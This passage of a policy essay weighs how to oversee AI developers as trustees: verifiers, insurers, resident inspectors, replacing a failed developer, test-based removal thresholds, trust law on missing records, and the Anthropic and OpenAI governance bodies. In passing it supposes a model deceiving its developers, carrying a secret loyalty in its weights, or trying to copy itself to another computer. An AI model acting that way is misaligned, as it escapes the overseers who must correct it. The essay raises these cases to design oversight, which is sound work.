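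A lawsuit can go further, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI could ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, but it couldn't limit the state to questioning employees it had approved. As a form of oversight, though, litigation is slow and usually starts after something has gone wrong.

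### Licensed verifiers, insurers and resident inspectors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market". The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private organisations to check for them. Every developer would have to hire one of these verifiers. The verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government agency can, and would compete to find better methods. The government would only have to judge the verifiers, which should take less expertise than judging every model.

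SB 813, a bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, originally proposed voluntary certification of AI systems. The attorney general would designate private verifiers, and developers whose systems they certified would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient verifier, since they would get the same protection with less trouble. If a verifier wrongly certified a dangerous model, people harmed by the model might find it harder to win compensation.

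The main objection to all such schemes is that developers would choose their own evaluators. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Industrial plants there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which auditors were randomly assigned to plants, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

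The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI system would deceive its developers. But a regulator could still copy the design by charging developers a levy, assigning verifiers from an approved list and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, is narrower. It would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it wouldn't require any developer to undergo an audit.

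Insurers might be stricter than verifiers because they lose money when they miss a danger. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that won't show its logs, and a law that made insurance compulsory would give insurers a strong right of access. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses beyond what it must pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is $10 million, or 1% of that. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers are still asking governments to settle which AI risks they may exclude.

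The remaining possibility is continuous public supervision. The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants and requires each plant's owner to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. This is very close to what Altman promised, but the regulator chooses and employs the inspectors, and the owner cannot remove them for a report it dislikes. They are also there before any accident and can see how the plant runs on an ordinary day.

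AI systems change much faster than nuclear plants, which makes continuous supervision more useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want regular deep assessments, automated monitoring, and new reviews after major releases or incidents. Public inspectors could do this work if the agency had enough people who understood it. A government that cannot match a developer's salaries could appoint METR or a university team as its inspectors, with a legal right of entry and a budget the developer does not control. If the developer is a government agency, the inspectors would have to answer to the legislature or a court, because an executive that runs the AI could otherwise dismiss them.

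## Whether a trustee could still be removed and replaced

Even after a trustee is shown to have failed, there may be no one who can take over its work. OpenAI's board ran into this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had the legal power to do this, and it named an interim chief executive the same day. Then more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

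Outsiders still disagree about whether OpenAI's board was right about Altman. Even if it was, it could replace the chief executive but not the staff. If overseers catch a trustee failing but cannot replace it, the trustee keeps its position and learns that being caught has few consequences. A trustee is just as secure if nobody can tell that it has failed, even when several successors are willing to take over.

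### What a successor could copy

AI might make a trustee easier to replace. When an experienced engineer leaves, much of what she knows goes with her, and her successor may need years to learn it. If AI agents do her work, more of the know-how is in weights, code and records of past experiments, which a successor can copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. The successor could then ask the copy to explain the old code. So although automation deprives overseers of human witnesses, it could make a developer less dependent on particular people.

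Banking regulators already prepare for quick handovers. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually closes it on a Friday, and its customers can often bank with another institution on Monday. The agency can move this fast because it has examined the bank's records and looked for a buyer beforehand.

A successor might not need the trustee's model. If a rival's model or an open-weight one is good enough for most users, they can switch to it, and removing the trustee inconveniences them for only a few weeks.

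The trustee holds the model's weights. A court can order it to hand them over, but overseers may be unable to tell whether they have received the latest version or all the code needed to run it. Copying makes it easier to install a successor but harder to remove the old trustee, which can keep a copy. Unlike a trustee who gives up land, a developer that gives up a model might still have it, and then two organisations would control the model, one of them unfit.

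A successor would also need hardware. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public. To continue the company's work at its present scale, a successor would have to take over many of those contracts or find as much computing power elsewhere. It would also need staff, at least until AI agents can run a laboratory by themselves.

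Any secret loyalty in the weights would pass to the successor, who might spend years running a model that still served the old trustee. Training a new model from scratch on data the successor has checked would reduce this risk, but would lose most of the time saved by copying the weights.

Overseers could prepare by having an independent custodian hold a current copy of the weights, code and records. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a six-month-old copy can handle tasks only about 35% as long as the trustee's latest model can, while a one-month-old copy can handle tasks about 84% as long. But frequent deposits would give thieves a second place to steal a recent model from, so the custodian would need security as good as the developer's.

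A trustee is easiest to replace when a custodian has a recent copy of the model, another organisation has the hardware and enough staff to run it, and the successor can test it with tools the old trustee didn't build. Replacement is hardest when one developer is far ahead and its best system exists only on its own machines.

### When a test result justifies removal

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a trustee has committed a serious breach, and the overseers have a test that catches 80% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5% of sound cases. In 2,000 such cases, the test would catch 80 of the 100 breaches and raise 95 false alarms among the 1,900 sound cases. An alarm would therefore be correct in 80 cases out of 175, or about 46% of the time.

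Now suppose the overseers have come to depend on the trustee's own tools, and the test catches only 20% of breaches.

| | Test catches 80% of breaches | Test catches 20% of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 2,000 cases | 175 (80 correct) | 115 (20 correct) |
| Chance of breach after an alarm | 46% | 17% |
| Chance of breach after a clean report | 1.1% | 4.2% |

With the weaker test, a clean report lowers the estimated chance of a breach only from 5% to 4.2%. An alarm is also much less informative than before.

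Whether an alarm justifies removal depends on how hard the trustee is to replace. Let p be the chance of a breach, H the harm that a trustee in breach would do if it stayed, and R the cost of removal, including any harm caused by the successor's inexperience. If removal would prevent all of H, it is worth doing when

p > R/H

If the harm from removing the trustee (R) is a fifth of the harm from the breach (H), removal is justified only when the probability of a breach is above 20%. An alarm from the better test raises the probability above that threshold, but an alarm from the weaker test doesn't, so no result from the weaker test would justify removal. If R is greater than H, as with the irreplaceable trustee, overseers should keep the trustee even when they are certain of the breach. If R falls to a tenth of H, perhaps because a custodian has a recent copy of everything, even an alarm from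 the weaker test is enough to justify removal. Preparing a successor can therefore partly make up for poor detection.

A low threshold has a drawback, because more than half of the alarms are false even with the better test. An alarm should therefore usually lead to a second examination before removal. If the second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, a second alarm raises the chance of a breach from 46% to 93%, while a clean result lowers it to 15%. Correlated errors would make both results less informative. Meanwhile, the overseers could stop the trustee from releasing or training new models, which is less drastic than removal and so needs less evidence.

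A worse problem with a removal rule that responds only to alarms is that alarms also fall when detection gets worse. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, the number of alarms in 2,000 cases falls from 175 to 115, and a trustee could present this as an improvement in its conduct. The rule should therefore also respond to a drop in the detection rate, which overseers can measure by planting faults. If the rate drops, they should order a full inspection even when every report is clean.

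The starting figure of 5% is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. An alarm from the better test raises the chance of a breach to 14% if that chance was 1% before the test, and to 80% if it was 20%. A trustee and its critics could therefore agree about the test and still disagree about removal. Settling the threshold and the starting figure before anyone knows the result would help.

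### Who suffers when records are missing

Courts have dealt for centuries with trustees who control the evidence of their own conduct. An ordinary trustee manages property for beneficiaries and may be the only person who knows what happened to the money. ACTEC Foundation's *Addressing Incomplete or Lost Records During Fiduciary Administration* quotes a rule from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow. Under that rule, a trustee who fails to keep proper records must pay for any loss this causes, and a court reviewing the accounts may resolve doubts against the trustee.

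The Nebraska Supreme Court stated the rule more strongly in *In re Rolf H. Brennemann Testamentary Trust* (2014), holding that "all doubts" go against a trustee without proper records. A court can also order an accounting, and if anyone questions it, the trustees must prove that it is complete and accurate.

The rule is sensible because a beneficiary cannot prove what a missing ledger contained. If she had to, a dishonest trustee would benefit from destroying it. The same is true of an AI developer's logs. Suppose an overseer suspects that a model tried to copy itself to another computer in March, and the developer deleted its March logs. Under the trust rule, the developer would have to show that the attempt didn't happen, or accept that a court may assume it did.

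Trustees have tried to avoid these duties by agreement. CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, a chapter of a law casebook, includes a dispute over a trust document that excused the trustees from accounting. The appeal court refused to apply the clause. The trial judge had observed that such a clause may be evidence that nobody intended to create a trust. An AI company that claimed to act for humanity but did not have to account to anyone for what it did would raise the same doubt about whether a trust was intended.

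The protection is incomplete. In *All doubts are resolved against the trustee*, Rounds describes a 2018 Texas case in which a dead trustee left very few records. His executor defeated claims of self-dealing by relying on a clause in the trust document that limited the trustee's liability. So it matters who drafts an agreement between a developer and its overseers, and whether it contains such a clause.

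It is better to avoid arguments over missing records. The *Maine Revised Statutes* require many trustees to ensure that, where feasible, the trust's interest in property appears in records kept by someone other than the trustee or a beneficiary. For example, a bank would list an account under the trust's name. A developer could similarly send a digital fingerprint of each day's logs to an outside custodian. The fingerprint would not reveal the logs' contents, but anyone who later received the logs could use it to check whether the developer had altered them.

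Maine's statute follows the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form. Under the Code, a court may remove a trustee for a serious breach, or for persistent failure to manage the trust effectively if removal best serves the beneficiaries. It may also remove a trustee because circumstances have changed substantially, but only if a suitable successor is available.

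None of this applies directly to an AI company just because it promises to benefit the public. The company's directors owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its stockholders, and a person harmed by its models is not the beneficiary of a trust. To put the burden of missing evidence on a developer, a legislature would have to pass a law or write the rule into a licence.

### Mandates that lapse without evidence

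Such a licence could expire or become narrower whenever outsiders could not verify the trustee's performance. For example, a developer might be allowed to let AI agents run its research only as long as independent inspectors could confirm that its monitoring covered every agent. If they couldn't, the developer would have to return to the level of automation they had last verified. The overseers would not have to prove misconduct, because the trustee would have to earn each renewal, which would give it a reason to design systems that outsiders can check.

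The licence has to specify claims that an honest trustee can prove. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors cannot yet rule out elaborate deception by a company, so a rule that required them to do so would end every developer's mandate at once. A developer can show that the model it released is the file that inspectors tested, or that its logs for a given month are complete. It deserves blame if it fails to produce evidence that it could have kept, but not if the inspectors never arrive or nobody yet knows how to run the test. A court should decide which of these happened, because a government might otherwise withhold inspections to get rid of a company it disliked.

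The main objection is that lapsing mandates could force a handover to someone less competent. Suppose the incumbent has a 4% chance of a serious breach, and an inexperienced successor has a 10% chance of causing an equally damaging accident. Removing the incumbent because nobody can verify its work would more than double the risk. A sudden stop could also harm hospitals and other customers that rely on the incumbent's models.

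This is a good argument against automatic handovers, but a weaker one against narrowing a trustee's powers, because a developer that loses permission to train its next model can still run the existing one for its customers. Overseers also can't know that the incumbent is safer than its successor without evidence of how it performs. The incumbent has failed to provide that evidence, and if this counts against it as a trustee, it should also count against its claim to be the safest choice.

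Narrowing has drawbacks too. A developer that has to pause may fall behind a less careful rival in a country without such a rule. And if no successor is ready when a whole mandate expires, the legislature will probably extend it at the last minute, and the trustee will expect the extension. Overseers can make expiry a credible threat only if they arrange a replacement first.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

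Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body whose job is partly to hold the company to its mission. Both bodies can change who directs the company. This is much easier than moving its work to another organisation, because the weights, computers and contracts stay where they are, and so do the employees if they accept the new leaders. But the new leaders also inherit any hidden flaws in the company's models and records.

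According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust consists of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its public share sale, describes a special class of stock, Class T, that generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it chooses.

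The Trust may also need the founders' help to get or change its majority on the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of a board committee, which the founders will probably control. (The article rounds the founders' votes to 51%, so it may be imprecise about other details.) The need for the founders' help would matter most if they were the people who had failed.

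Vacancies can also weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the filing. The Trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of those had been empty since a director resigned in May. If the Trust's three remaining directors voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie.

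The stockholders may also be able to overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this worry before the filing, when Anthropic had published few details. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. There is a reasonable case for some such power, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a Trust that had gone wrong. But here the power belongs to the people the Trust is supposed to check.

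The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic, in the filing, calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This resembles the case for guardianship that Dahl rejected, and it is also a claim that the founders would be hard to replace. That may be true, but an incumbent's saying so is weak evidence, because good and bad trustees would both make the claim.

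The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that after most of the founders leave, the directors will begin serving three-year terms in three groups, so only about a third will face election in any year. This would protect the company from a hostile takeover, but it would also slow stockholders' efforts to replace a board that had failed.

The Trust needs information as well as votes. According to loops, Anthropic has to tell it in advance about certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* notes that the Trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. But the trustees would not learn from notice of a transfer whether a model had misbehaved inside the company. They would need logs and someone able to interpret them.

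The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Bernanke is in much the same position as Goldman's novice, since he knows a great deal about institutions but has to rely on other people to tell him whether a model's safety tests are sound. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), as is usual, the company assesses its own progress and the Trust adds a closing commentary. The Trust could do more with its votes if it hired a few analysts and received METR's unredacted reports on Anthropic.

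### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has a stronger formal position. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of stock. Delaware News (2025) lists the same powers among the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model, which is a less drastic remedy than removing anyone.

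The Foundation has better rights to information too. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that the Foundation keeps its access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and operational resources. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major governance changes. The safety committee will receive the findings that Transluce cannot publish about internal-only models.

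But when the restructuring took effect in October 2025, most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. A director in both roles is well informed, but might have to remove herself for a decision she had approved. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a financial stake in the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation holds ordinary shares, so a removal that alarmed investors would cost it money.

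In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the company's original plan, counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. The group considers the result a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

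The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, which partly contradicts him, but the dismissal lasted less than a week, which supports his conclusion. The Foundation's powers to appoint and remove directors would not have prevented Altman's return, which depended on where several hundred engineers were willing to work.

If AI agents did most of OpenAI's research, a staff threat to leave would matter less, and the Foundation could dismiss a chief executive without losing the company's ability to operate. But the chief executive would also need the staff less and could ignore their objections. Whether the Foundation or the chief executive gained more would depend largely on who could control the agents during the days when both claimed to be in charge. If only the chief executive's office held the credentials, the Foundation could win the vote and its new directors would still be unable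 to control the agents.
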